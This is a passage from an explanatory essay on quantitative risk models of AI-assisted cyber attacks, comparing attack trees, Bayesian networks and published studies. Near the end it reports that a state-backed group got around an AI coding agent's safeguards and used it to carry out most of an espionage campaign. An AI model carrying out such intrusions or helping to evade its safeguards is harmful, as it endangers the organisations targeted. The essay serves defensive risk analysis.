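Someone who surveys the firms will find break-ins at 2.8% of those with the safeguard on (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%) and at 18.4% of those with it off (0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 20%). The safeguard seems to prevent 85% of break-ins. But most firms that have it on also have a skilled team. If a regulator switched it on everywhere, the average risk would be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%, and with the safeguard off everywhere it would be 12%. The true reduction is half. In symbols, with *Y* for a break-in, *G* for the safeguard and *T* for the team, the two calculations are:

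observing: *P*(*Y* | *G*) = sum over *T* of *P*(*T* | *G*) × *P*(*Y* | *T*, *G*)

intervening: *P*(*Y* | do(*G*)) = sum over *T* of *P*(*T*) × *P*(*Y* | *T*, *G*)

They differ only in how they weight the two kinds of firm, because finding the safeguard already on is evidence about the team, while switching it on is not.

Estimates of uplift are open to the same mistake. If skilled criminals take up AI sooner than unskilled ones, criminals who use AI will succeed more often than those who don't, even if it gives them no help. The "with AI" and "without AI" in the formula for uplift therefore have to be interventions. An experiment that assigns access to AI at random meets this requirement directly. An analyst who has only records of real attacks needs a causal graph, or equivalent assumptions, to justify the comparison.

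Whether AI made the difference in one particular attack is harder to determine, because nobody can observe the same attack both with and without it. Suppose an experiment finds that 30% of attempts succeed with AI and 12% without. The probability that a successful attempt with AI would have failed without it could then be anywhere from 60% to 100%. Dawid explains that a structural causal model, in which each variable is an exact function of its parents and a random error, gives a single answer. But other structural models fit the same data equally well and give different answers, so the result depends on which model the modeller chooses. This does not affect estimates of total uplift, which need only the average success rates.

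### Assumptions behind the arrows

A causal graph must have no loops, because the factorisation needs an order in which every variable comes after its parents. No such order exists if *X* influences *Y* and *Y* influences *X*. When a causal map contains a genuine loop, Nadkarni and Shenoy remove it by splitting a variable into an earlier and a later one. For example, a past accident can damage a car's performance, and poor performance can lead to a future accident, so "accident record" becomes two variables, one for past accidents and one for future accidents. The same method works for attackers and defenders who respond to each other, though the graph grows with every period the analyst adds.

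The arrows must also be right. Dawid quotes a definition by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, in which a missing arrow means that one variable has no direct causal effect on another. Here, "direct" means that the effect does not pass through any other variable on the graph.

Hernán and Robins also require the graph to include every common cause of any two variables on it, even if nobody has measured that cause. An analyst who left the security team out of the safeguard example would mistake the 85% for the effect of the safeguard. The graph's maker therefore has to think of every common cause, much as the maker of an attack tree has to think of every attack. Inspecting either finished diagram cannot confirm that nothing is missing, although there are sometimes hints in the data that a common cause has been left out.

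Finally, changing one variable must not change how the others depend on their causes. For example, switching on the safeguard must not itself alter how attackers behave towards the firms that have it, unless the graph includes that reaction. Dawid stresses that this assumption is strong when a modeller applies it to every variable at once, and thinks modellers should defend it case by case.

He also considers informal definitions like Hernán and Robins's too vague to test, because they rely on terms such as "direct cause" that nobody has defined independently of the graph. He proposes drawing interventions as separate nodes. The intervention node for *X* has the value "idle" when *X* is left to its usual causes, and otherwise has the value that somebody has set *X* to. Readers can then see which interventions the modeller had in mind, and need not assume that every arrow is causal.

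Few modellers draw these nodes, and writers often mix the terms. Even Pearl, in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, describes the links of a Bayesian network as "causal influences". In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson and colleagues define the arrows as "probabilistic interactions and influences" between variables, but later write that the structure encodes causal relationships. They want to use such a network to find which defensive measure would reduce risk the most. That is a question about intervention, so their arrows have to be causal, and showing that the network matches past data would not be enough to establish this.

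### Attack graphs

Despite the similar name, an attack graph is a different kind of diagram, and it covers one computer network. Software computes it from a list of the known weaknesses on each machine and the connections between machines. A path through the graph is a sequence of weaknesses that an attacker could use. In 2002 Oleg Sheyner and colleagues generated attack graphs automatically with a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a formal model.

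An arrow in an attack graph means that one step makes another possible. In a causal graph, an arrow can also start from something other than an attacker's action, such as a firm's spending on security or the price of access to an AI model. A computer builds an attack graph from a list of weaknesses, so the graph includes combinations that a person drawing a tree might miss. But it can't include a weakness missing from the list, and finding unknown weaknesses is one of the abilities that worry AI developers most.

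Bayesian attack graphs add probabilities to attack graphs. *A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions* (Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer) traces them to Frigault and Wang, who filled in the probability tables using a public system for scoring software weaknesses. Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray (2012) added nodes for defences, so that a firm could choose the best set for its circumstances. Analysts can also update the probabilities when an alarm goes off, allowing for the chance that it is false. None of these additions extends the list of weaknesses the software started with.

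### From a tree to a network

An analyst who already has an attack tree need not start again to get a Bayesian network. Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, give a recipe for fault trees, and because basic attack trees have the same gates it works for them too:

- For each basic step, make a variable without parents and give it the leaf's probability. If the same step appears at several leaves, make only one variable for all of them.
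- For each gate, make a variable and draw arrows to it from everything directly below the gate.
- In the table for an AND gate, enter a probability of 1 if all the parents are true and 0 otherwise. For an OR gate, enter 1 if at least one parent is true and 0 otherwise.

In Schneier's safe example, eavesdropping becomes a variable with two parents. The probability that both parents are true is 12%, and continuing to the root gives a 98% chance of opening the safe, the same figures as in the tree. Repeated leaves become a single variable, so the calculation counts a shared step, such as Kuipers's hired expert, only once.

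*Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping fault trees into Bayesian networks* (Bobbio and Portinale, 2001) shows that any fault tree can be converted into a Bayesian network that yields all the usual results. The network can also be used to answer questions that are awkward to answer with a tree. Portinale and Bobbio analyse an industrial controller that has three parallel channels in case one breaks down, and a 22% chance of failing within 400,000 hours. Before any failure is observed, each digital input unit is slightly more likely to be faulty than each output unit, at 10.6% against 9.3%. Once the controller is known to have failed, each output unit is the more likely to be faulty, at 20.4% against 17.2%, because the design has more backup on the input side. An investigator could reason in the same way from a successful attack to the steps that probably made it possible.

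Changing the converted network lets it represent things that the tree could not. Portinale and Bobbio suppose that the controller has a spare power supply, which is available 30% of the time when the main ones are down. In the relevant table, they therefore change the probability that a power failure stops the controller from 1 to 0.7. They also add arrows from the power supplies to the processors, because a surge can damage a processor. A fault tree cannot include these arrows, because the power supplies and processors are all leaves.

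Kordy and colleagues prefer to keep the tree. They draw a separate Bayesian network that contains only the basic steps and shows how these affect one another. The tree determines which combinations of steps reach the goal, and the network supplies the probability of each combination:

*P*(goal) = sum over all combinations *x* of *f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is 1 if the combination achieves the goal according to the tree and 0 if it doesn't, and *p*(*x*) comes from the network. For the attack that needs both *A* and *B*, only one combination achieves the goal, and its probability is 9%. The number of combinations doubles with each added step, but Kordy and colleagues use an algorithm that avoids checking them all. On a small example with six basic steps, it took 0.03 seconds instead of 3.4. A similar gain isn't guaranteed for large trees, because the gain depends on how densely the variables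 are connected.

They list the separation of logic from probability as an advantage over earlier work, including a 2004 method by Qin and Lee that converts the attack tree itself. The separation lets reviewers check the list of attacks in the tree without understanding the probabilities.

An analyst can model some interventions with an ordinary tree, for instance by marking a leaf as impossible, but interventions on a common cause are harder to model. Suppose that a developer removes capability *C* from its AI model. In the network, the chance that both steps succeed falls from 9% to 1%. An analyst with only the tree would have to know that both leaves depend on *C* and lower each from 18% to 10%. The tree would then also give 1%, but because it started at 3.2%, the measure would seem to cut the risk to about a third instead of a ninth.

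A network can therefore correct the probability of a listed attack and the estimated benefit of a safeguard, but converting a tree into a network adds no attacks. The network for the safe has the same eight attacks as Schneier's tree. If he had forgotten that a burglar could cut the safe open, both the tree and the network would give a 91% chance of opening it instead of 98%.

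## Published risk models of AI-assisted cyber attacks

Only a few teams have published risk models of AI-assisted cyber attacks, and their diagrams are simpler than the methods allow. The most detailed come from SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models, each for a different kind of attack. They rejected attack trees and presented each model as a Bayesian network. In practice each model is a single chain of steps, which an analyst could also draw as one AND gate.

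### Nine scenarios

SaferAI sorted possible attacks by actor, target and vector (the means of attack). It took the actors from a five-level scale of "operational capacity", which runs from amateur hackers (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). RAND, an American research institute, devised the scale to describe who might steal an AI model's weights. SaferAI took the targets from American and British government lists of critical sectors. For the vectors, it began with a list by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had analysed real attempts to use AI in attacks. Many entries on that list, such as phishing, are only one step of an attack, so SaferAI worked with cybersecurity experts to define complete attacks.

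The team then narrowed the combinations by favouring attacks that had been common in the past, dropping combinations it considered unrealistic, keeping only those where it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and removing near-duplicates.

| Scenario | Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and fraudulent business email |
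| 2 | OC2 | Same | Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords |
| 3 | OC2 | Same | Theft of passwords for resale |
| 4 | OC3 | Same | Denial of service |
| 5 | OC3 | Small companies | Ransomware |
| 6 | OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
| 7 | OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage |
| 8 | OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage |
| 9 | OC5 | Targets of interest to states | Espionage |

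These filters favour familiar routes to harm, because an attack that has never happened scores zero for historical prevalence. The team also excluded attacks on critical infrastructure by amateurs, who generally lack the ability, but a sufficiently capable AI model might give them that ability.

Murray and colleagues chose scenarios where they thought AI would help, so a rise in risk across most of them is weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole. They acknowledge that a developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know the change in total cyber risk. They often had to narrow a scenario further to estimate it accurately, so covering more of the total would take many more risk models.

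### SaferAI's case against attack trees

Murray and colleagues assume that an analyst using an attack tree would draw it for one specific computer network and treat that network as typical of its class. They object that this would hide how much AI's help to attackers varies between networks, and that data are scarce for particular network set-ups. They also argue that a full tree might need more expert estimates than anyone could collect, and that modelling the dependencies between so many quantities could lead to overfitting, in which a model reproduces accidents of the data. They conclude that attack trees capture "the wrong level of abstraction" for their work.

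SaferAI's points about variation and scarce data are objections to trees of particular networks, but an attack tree can be more general. Mauw and Oostdijk's definition allows a leaf as broad as "gain access". The number of estimates is a more serious problem, but it affects Bayesian networks at least as much, because their probability tables grow with every added arrow. SaferAI's argument therefore supports a coarser model more than a different kind of diagram. It also does not address missing routes, and by giving up trees the team gave up most of the OR gates, where an attack tree lists the attacker's alternatives.

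### One chain with a shared parent

SaferAI built its chains from the 14 ATT&CK tactics. For each scenario, the team generally kept a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. The team sometimes set the chance of success at reconnaissance to 100%, because an attacker who fails there never launches the attack, and the model already counts this as fewer attempts. It sometimes did the same for evading defences, because the probabilities for the other steps already reflected how well the attacker stayed hidden.

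The team split a tactic into specific techniques only where this would improve the estimate, for example because AI helps more with some techniques than with others. It then combined the techniques with AND, OR or a third rule, CHOICE. An attacker can try all the techniques in the same attack under OR, but only one under CHOICE. This distinction removes the ambiguity that led to two answers for Schneier's safe, 98% and 80%.

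The probability that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given success at the steps before it:

*P*(attack) = *P*(*s*₁) × *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × *P*(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

This formula holds for any set of events and doesn't require them to be independent. But an expert would struggle to imagine success at seven earlier steps at once, so SaferAI asks only about the step immediately before, together with the AI model's benchmark score *B*:

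*P*(*s*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ₋₁, *B*)

The shortcut is exact if a step counts as a success only when all the earlier steps have succeeded. It also avoids the mistake of estimating each step in isolation. The benchmark score has an arrow to the steps that depend on it, so it acts as their common cause.

This is the main way the model does more than an AND gate. Murray and colleagues state that the network has too few parameters for "arbitrary inference". For example, it cannot give the probability of success at one tactic given success at another. An investigator therefore couldn't reason backwards from a successful attack to its likely steps, as Portinale and Bobbio did with their failed controller. The model also has no alternative paths through the tactics, so its attack suite, in Mauw and Oostdijk's sense, contains one attack, or a few where the team joined techniques by OR or CHOICE.

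The broad steps help account for unlisted routes, because an expert who estimates the chance of "initial access" can allow for ways of getting in that nobody has named. SaferAI kept this step broad for the most capable attackers because their methods are often unknown or highly varied. This advantage comes from the step's breadth rather than the graph's arrows, so an attack tree with an equally broad leaf would have it too.

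Broad steps are less useful for choosing safeguards. If a defender blocks one technique, the expert's single figure for the tactic doesn't show how easily attackers could switch to another. An OR gate would at least list the known alternatives.

Treating the nine scenarios separately causes further problems. In scenario 3, criminals steal passwords and sell them, but most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses them. Murray and colleagues modelled only one use, ransomware, and estimated that last stage roughly. They suggest joining the models in future, so that the output of one becomes the input to another.

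Attacks that do not currently happen are even harder to model. If no amateurs attack a certain kind of industrial plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and no multiplier for AI's help can raise it. The analyst has to choose an absolute number with no past rate to start from. Murray and colleagues distinguish even this case from a wholly novel threat, which they say would need another approach.

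### From benchmark scores to probabilities

SaferAI took its baseline mainly from data covering the previous two or three years, before criminals had widely adopted AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model, and the team usually accepted suggested changes. The data are biased because attackers and victims publish little. Attackers mostly reveal their successes, but calculating a success rate also requires a count of failures.

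To estimate AI's effect, the team examined two dozen cyber benchmarks and chose two. Cybench contains 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and described a model's capability by the hardest task it could complete. This assumes that a model that can do a hard task can do all the easier ones, which isn't always true. The benchmarks do not directly measure some relevant abilities, such as deceiving people.

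The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine experts estimated only scenario 5, ransomware against small companies. Even this one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, all with ranges and reasons. To reduce the work, the team did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

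The experts varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' has reason to give a wide range, so the team measured how strongly each expert's distance from the others correlated with the width of their range. The correlation averaged 0.38, from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability.

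For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, descriptions of five specialists with different backgrounds and asking it to answer as each. On scenario 5, where the team could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6% on average and by at most 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower.

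These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI model, even though they were told that it could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts' estimates are not necessarily right, but the disagreement is a good reason to distrust the totals for the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated.

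### What the nine models found

The study compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. "State of the art" meant the best benchmark results of late 2025, and "saturated" meant a hypothetical AI model that could do every task in both benchmarks. At the state-of-the-art level, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Expected harm rose further at the saturated level, and the uncertainty was also greater.

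Expected harm fell at the state-of-the-art level in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time could mislead or slow skilled attackers. But part of the fall seems to be an artefact of the shape of their estimates. Some baseline ranges included a small chance of very large values, which raised the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average even where they expected little change.

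To find where the uplift came from, the team divided it among the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. Because the model multiplies these four factors, the credit for each is the logarithm of its increase:

credit for a factor = log(value with AI ÷ baseline value)

For instance, if attempts and the chance of success both rise by half, they get equal credit. None of the four factors was the main driver across the scenarios, and attempts per attacker was not the largest driver in any of them. AI tended to help most with the tactics of initial access, execution (running the attacker's code) and impact (doing the damage), but the pattern varied widely.

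The paired scenarios tested whether AI would let attackers move on to larger and better-defended victims. The ransomware results showed little sign of this, since the number of attackers rose for small companies but hardly at all for large ones. The sabotage results were mixed. More attackers turned to large facilities, but successful attacks increased less there than at small facilities.

Murray and colleagues describe all these results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They hope that publishing the numbers will let critics identify which estimate they dispute. The "state of the art" they modelled was soon out of date. By July 2026, the best Cybench score had reached about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues excluded the benchmark because they considered it saturated.

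### Ten pathways added together

Anterola and colleagues cover a wider range of crime with a simpler structure. They divide the estimated $500 billion of annual cybercrime damage among ten pathways, two for each of five tiers of attacker, and calculate the extra harm on each:

extra harm = *q* × *N*₀ × *P* × *h*

Here *N*₀ is the baseline number of attempts, *q* is the number of extra attempts that AI brings as a fraction of *N*₀, *P* is the chance that each extra attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm per success. For phishing, the calculation is 0.2 × 80 million × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion. The following totals are for public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

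| Attacker tier | Pathways | Baseline harm per year | Extra harm with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Phishing; common malware | $120 billion | $26.40 billion |
| AT2 | Fraudulent business email; ransomware against smaller firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| AT3 | Ransomware and data theft against larger firms | $150 billion | $18.00 billion |
| AT4 | Attacks using unknown flaws; attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
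| AT5 | Disruption of critical infrastructure; national-scale attacks | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.90 billion |

About 73% of the extra harm comes from the two lowest tiers, which commit high-volume, low-skill crime. This share results from values that Anterola and colleagues chose to illustrate the method, and they do not present it as an empirical finding. They also adjusted the baseline figures until they added up to $500 billion. Even if the AI model could never complete a full attack on a corporate network, the extra harm would still total about $49.9 billion, so the total depends only modestly on the advanced capabilities that developers' thresholds describe.

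The formula also includes only the extra attempts attributed to AI. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, that pathway would contribute $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. The model also omits defenders' use of AI, which could lower the total. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if better defences removed three quarters of the extra harm in the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

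The tiny figures for the top two tiers depend on the assumption that AI would mostly attract less skilled newcomers, who would usually fail. That assumption seems less likely to hold for later models such as Astra, the first to reach OpenAI's Critical level.

Adding the pathways treats them as separate, which Anterola and colleagues acknowledge they are not. Stolen passwords can lead to ransomware, for example, and an attack on a supplier can lead to extortion of its customers. They write that a mature model should represent such dependencies with "an attack tree or causal graph", and propose this formula:

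*E*[*H*] = sum over outcomes of *P*(outcome | dependencies) × harm of that outcome

They offer the two methods as alternatives without choosing between them. They call the outcomes "leaf nodes", but the leaves of an attack tree are the attacker's basic steps, and harm comes from the results of an attack. The formula better fits an event tree, whose branches end in outcomes.

### Estimating the steps or the total

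SaferAI's approach assumes that experts do better with many narrow questions than with one broad question. Sceptics would instead describe everything a new AI model can do and ask experts how much damage it will cause in a year. An expert answering this broad question can allow for effects that a fixed chain leaves out. For instance, if an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will attempt it, and victims who lose enough money will improve their defences.

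The sceptics also distrust the agreement that experts reach on narrow questions. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. The modeller has then settled the most important question by choosing the structure, and the ranges around the final estimate will not reflect that disagreement.

SaferAI's modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. With a broad question, two experts may give different answers because they imagine different attacks. A decomposed model also shows which factors contribute most to the risk, and so which safeguards might help. Some older research on expert judgement favours decomposition, but the modellers accept that it may not apply to AI risk. They also accept that the gains from better answers could be lost when the model combines those answers. They would like to check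 the two methods against each other but have not yet done so.

Anterola and colleagues provide a revealing, if imperfect, comparison. They estimate the chance that an attacker in the third tier completes a whole attack in two ways. One multiplies the probabilities of the steps, taken from SaferAI's ransomware scenario:

1.00 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

The other estimate uses the simulated corporate network, where Mythos Preview completed the full attack in six of ten runs (60%); an earlier evaluation recorded three of ten. The two estimates differ by a factor of seven. Anterola and colleagues leave the discrepancy unresolved and use 60% for the headline figure. Using 8.4% would lower the extra harm from the third tier from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, and the total to about $52 billion.

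The comparison does not show that decomposition is wrong, because the step values come from ransomware against small companies, while the test involved taking over a corporate network from a fixed point of entry. But removing initial access from the product to match the test raises it only to 14%. Experts who are moderately too pessimistic about every step could be badly wrong about the whole attack, because the errors multiply. With seven uncertain steps, an average of 70% per step gives an overall probability of about 8%, while 93% gives 60%.

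The broad question may account for unlisted routes better, because experts who estimate total damage can include harm from attacks they cannot describe. But their answer does not show whether they have done so, or how much they have added.

### A causal structure without a risk estimate

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson and colleagues propose a model closer to a real causal graph. They start with the wording of a threshold and break it down into measurable variables, rather than following an attacker from step to step. Each variable can be relevant to several threat scenarios, so analysts can begin without a perfect scenario.

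The example is phishing. The attacker's variables include how realistic AI-written messages are, how well they are tailored to their targets, how much of the operation is automated and how many messages are sent. The defender's variables include email filtering and staff training. The final variable in the illustrative network is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Unlike SaferAI's chains, this structure has separate variables for defences, so it is better suited to examining what a change in defence would achieve.

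Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees because they think the "static structure" of a fault tree makes it hard to update as AI systems change. To update a Bayesian network, they suggest counting an expert's judgement as a certain number of past cases. If an expert's estimate of 30% counts as ten cases, and the event then occurs in five of ten real cases, the new estimate is (3 + 5) ÷ (10 + 10) = 40%.

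This kind of updating changes the numbers but not the variables or arrows. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that people must also regularly review the structure. If one of the ten cases involved a route missing from the network, somebody would have to notice and add it, as they would with a tree. Analysts can also convert a fault tree into a Bayesian network and update it the same way, so the two methods differ less than they appear to.

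They also criticize Monte Carlo simulations for typically needing historical data. SaferAI's study combined the two methods by running simulations on a Bayesian network, using ranges from experts.

The proposal is still at an early stage. Jackson and colleagues built small "toy" networks but do not report a risk estimate from them, and the phishing example stops before any money is lost. They argue that researchers have used Bayesian networks successfully where accident records are sparse, such as in studies of ship collisions and chains of accidents at chemical plants. Those examples make the approach credible, but the published numbers for AI-assisted attacks still come from simpler structures. Nobody can yet compare an estimate from a full causal graph with SaferAI's estimate for the same attack.

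### No agreed formalism

Members of both the SaferAI and the Jackson teams co-wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Jackson and colleagues list fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and two related kinds of graph as candidates, and report no consensus on which suits which class of AI risk. If two groups model the same scenario with different structures, their results are difficult to compare.

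Many participants doubted that more detailed models would help at present, because precise results from poor data give a false sense of accuracy. Participants also suggested that many current methods give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some possible scenarios. This follows only if their estimates for those scenarios are not too high. Anterola and colleagues, who ignore defensive uses of AI, describe their own figure as an upper bound. A model that omits some routes to harm and overestimates the risk from others gives neither a lower nor an upper bound.

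The workshop came closer to agreement on using several models instead of a single best one. A regulator deciding whether an AI model has crossed a threshold needs a clear answer near that threshold, while a defender choosing between safeguards needs an accurate account of cause and effect. Several models of the same risk could also be checked against one another. Even if their estimates of total damage differ, they may rank the safeguards in the same order, which may be enough for a decision. Weather forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well, but there is no comparable record of outcomes for catastrophic AI risks.

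Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they share sources. Anterola and colleagues took step probabilities from SaferAI, and both teams describe attacks in similar stages. Two such models could agree closely and still omit the same route to harm, whether they are attack trees or causal graphs.

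## What counts as an unknown route, and how analysts allow for it

A route can be missing from a risk model because the analyst considered it and dropped it, had all its parts but didn't put them together, or lacked an idea that the route depends on. Some of these gaps are much easier to close than others, though people call all of the missing routes "unknown".

### Four cases

Schneier's safe can illustrate the differences.

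| Case | Example | What the analyst lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain number | Cutting the safe open is on the tree, but its chance of success could be anywhere from 60% to 90% | A reliable value |
| New combination | The burglar reads half the code on a note and overhears the other half; both steps are on the tree, but no branch joins them | The link between the steps |
| New actor | The analyst leaves out cutting because this burglar has no equipment, and then cheap equipment goes on sale | A reason to expect this attack from this burglar |
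| Unknown step | The safe opens in a way that nobody has thought of | The step itself |

An uncertain number applies to an item already on the list. The analyst can ask more experts, widen the range or test how much the total depends on the value.

A person or a computer could find a new combination of listed steps by working through the possibilities, but there are so many that this is hard. The 14 ATT&CK tactics alone form 16,383 different sets, and Murray and colleagues point out that real attacks can also repeat a tactic or use the tactics in an unexpected order.

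Murray and colleagues class new actors, such as amateurs who might start attacking industrial plants, as a "known unknown", because an analyst can at least ask how many amateurs would try. They class a completely novel AI-enabled threat as an "unknown unknown". They say it would need a "different risk modeling approach", but do not propose one.

Their distinction does not cover new combinations of steps. Most of these seem closer to known unknowns, since somebody could write them down today. But if a combination works only because its steps affect each other in a way nobody understands, the analyst is missing a variable, and the gap belongs with the unknown steps.

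Whether a route is unknown also depends on who is asked. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, tell of a man in Los Angeles whose mailbox had a rattlesnake in it. He would have said there was no risk in reaching inside, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Similarly, an attacker or a specialist on another team may know a route that a published model omits. In practice, "nobody has thought of it" can only mean that nobody the analyst consulted has thought of it. Nobody can give a current example of an unknown step, because anyone who could describe one would have put it on the list.

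### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a test case for these definitions. In September 2025 the company detected a group, now known as GTG-1002, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack, and the AI did 80–90% of the work. At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

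The individual steps were mostly familiar, which suggests an old route taken at a new speed rather than a new route. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, the ATT&CK entry for the operation, lists each action under a technique heading. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because such entries consist of technique headings, and an action that fits none of them could not be listed. MITRE also created one of the headings, *Generate Content*, in March 2026, after the campaign, and files the AI's written records of the attacks under it.

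ATT&CK also had no category for an AI that conducts a whole attack by itself, according to AESOP Academy (2026), which summarises a later Anthropic analysis. Anthropic gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100 because an AI agent had combined standard techniques in sequence, not because it used unusual ones.

Sceptics doubt that even the speed achieved much. A press report in the AI Incident Database argues that the group's software tools had existed for years, and raises the question of whether more of the attacks would have succeeded with more human involvement. Nobody can answer that from the public record, because it contains no comparable campaign without AI.

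On this evidence, GTG-1002 followed an old route, and the AI changed the values of the factors along it. SaferAI's nine scenarios already included espionage by highly capable states. But the simulated experts, who thought AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers, expected the AI of late 2025 to reduce every main factor, including the volume of attacks. Anthropic's account partly supports this, since Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, but it is harder to reconcile with a fall in volume. One campaign cannot establish what happened to espionage as a whole, but it does show that an estimate can be doubtful even when the scenarios include the route.

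Whether a route counts as unknown also depends on how finely the list divides scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick note that the scenarios in a risk analysis are categories. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. GTG-1002 fits a list with the entry "espionage by a state", but not one that specifies human operators at every step. SaferAI's chains also have no variable for how long an attack takes. If speed made attacks harder to stop, the experts would have to include that effect in another estimate.

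The campaign had one step that attacks without AI lack, which was getting around Claude's safeguards. Murray and colleagues left this step out because determined attackers could still get past the safeguards of leading AI models. They suggest multiplying future risk estimates by the probability that an attacker gains unrestricted access to the AI.

The later spread of GTG-1002's methods is a clearer example of the new-actor case. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), these methods have spread to "every class of actors we investigated". A hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against multiple victims that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson and colleagues describe an earlier case, in which a criminal with limited technical skills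 used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in one month. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such campaigns are.

These cases matter for risk models because analysts often use skill to decide which attacks to leave out. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) say in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a longer account of the same work, that the patterns challenge the assumption that an actor's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how dangerous the actor is. SaferAI relied on a similar assumption when it dropped amateur attacks on infrastructure as unrealistic, but it published its filters, so a reviewer can easily find the omission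 and put the scenario back.

### Reactor safety and the incomplete list

Nuclear engineers faced the problem of missing routes half a century earlier. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al.) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, analysed two reactors and put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

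In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire knocked out many of one reactor's safety systems at once. It also exposed an omission in the 1974 draft by Rasmussen's team, which had not analysed fires in any depth. The team added an estimate for fires to the final version. Fire was a missing scenario, and it is also a common cause of failure, because it can disable equipment whose failures a fault tree treats as independent.

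In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the study's method but could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, and thought its error ranges were much too narrow. The panel also held that no set of trees can be mathematically complete. Analysts can instead aim for reasonable assurance that whatever they have left out contributes little to the risk. This is more attainable than a full list, but it still requires an argument about things that are not on the list. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

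Two months later, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. The operators believed from misleading instrument readings that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

The accident partly vindicated the study. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, whereas Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, minor faults and human error contributed more to the risk. The study had therefore covered this general type of accident. But analysts at the time mostly modelled operators who failed to act, and paid little attention to operators who might turn down a safety system that was working. Operators could not have learned from such a broad category which mistake to avoid.

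Some people in the industry already knew about this route, including the operators' mistake, even though it was missing from the trees. In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back emergency cooling after a relief valve stuck open. Their reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. The warning from that incident never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

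The accident is weaker evidence about the study's numbers. American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so the study's estimate implied about a 2% chance that one of them would already have melted. That is a reason to suspect that the estimate was too low, but it does not show whether the study missed scenarios or assigned the wrong probabilities to the ones it listed.

### A scenario called "other"

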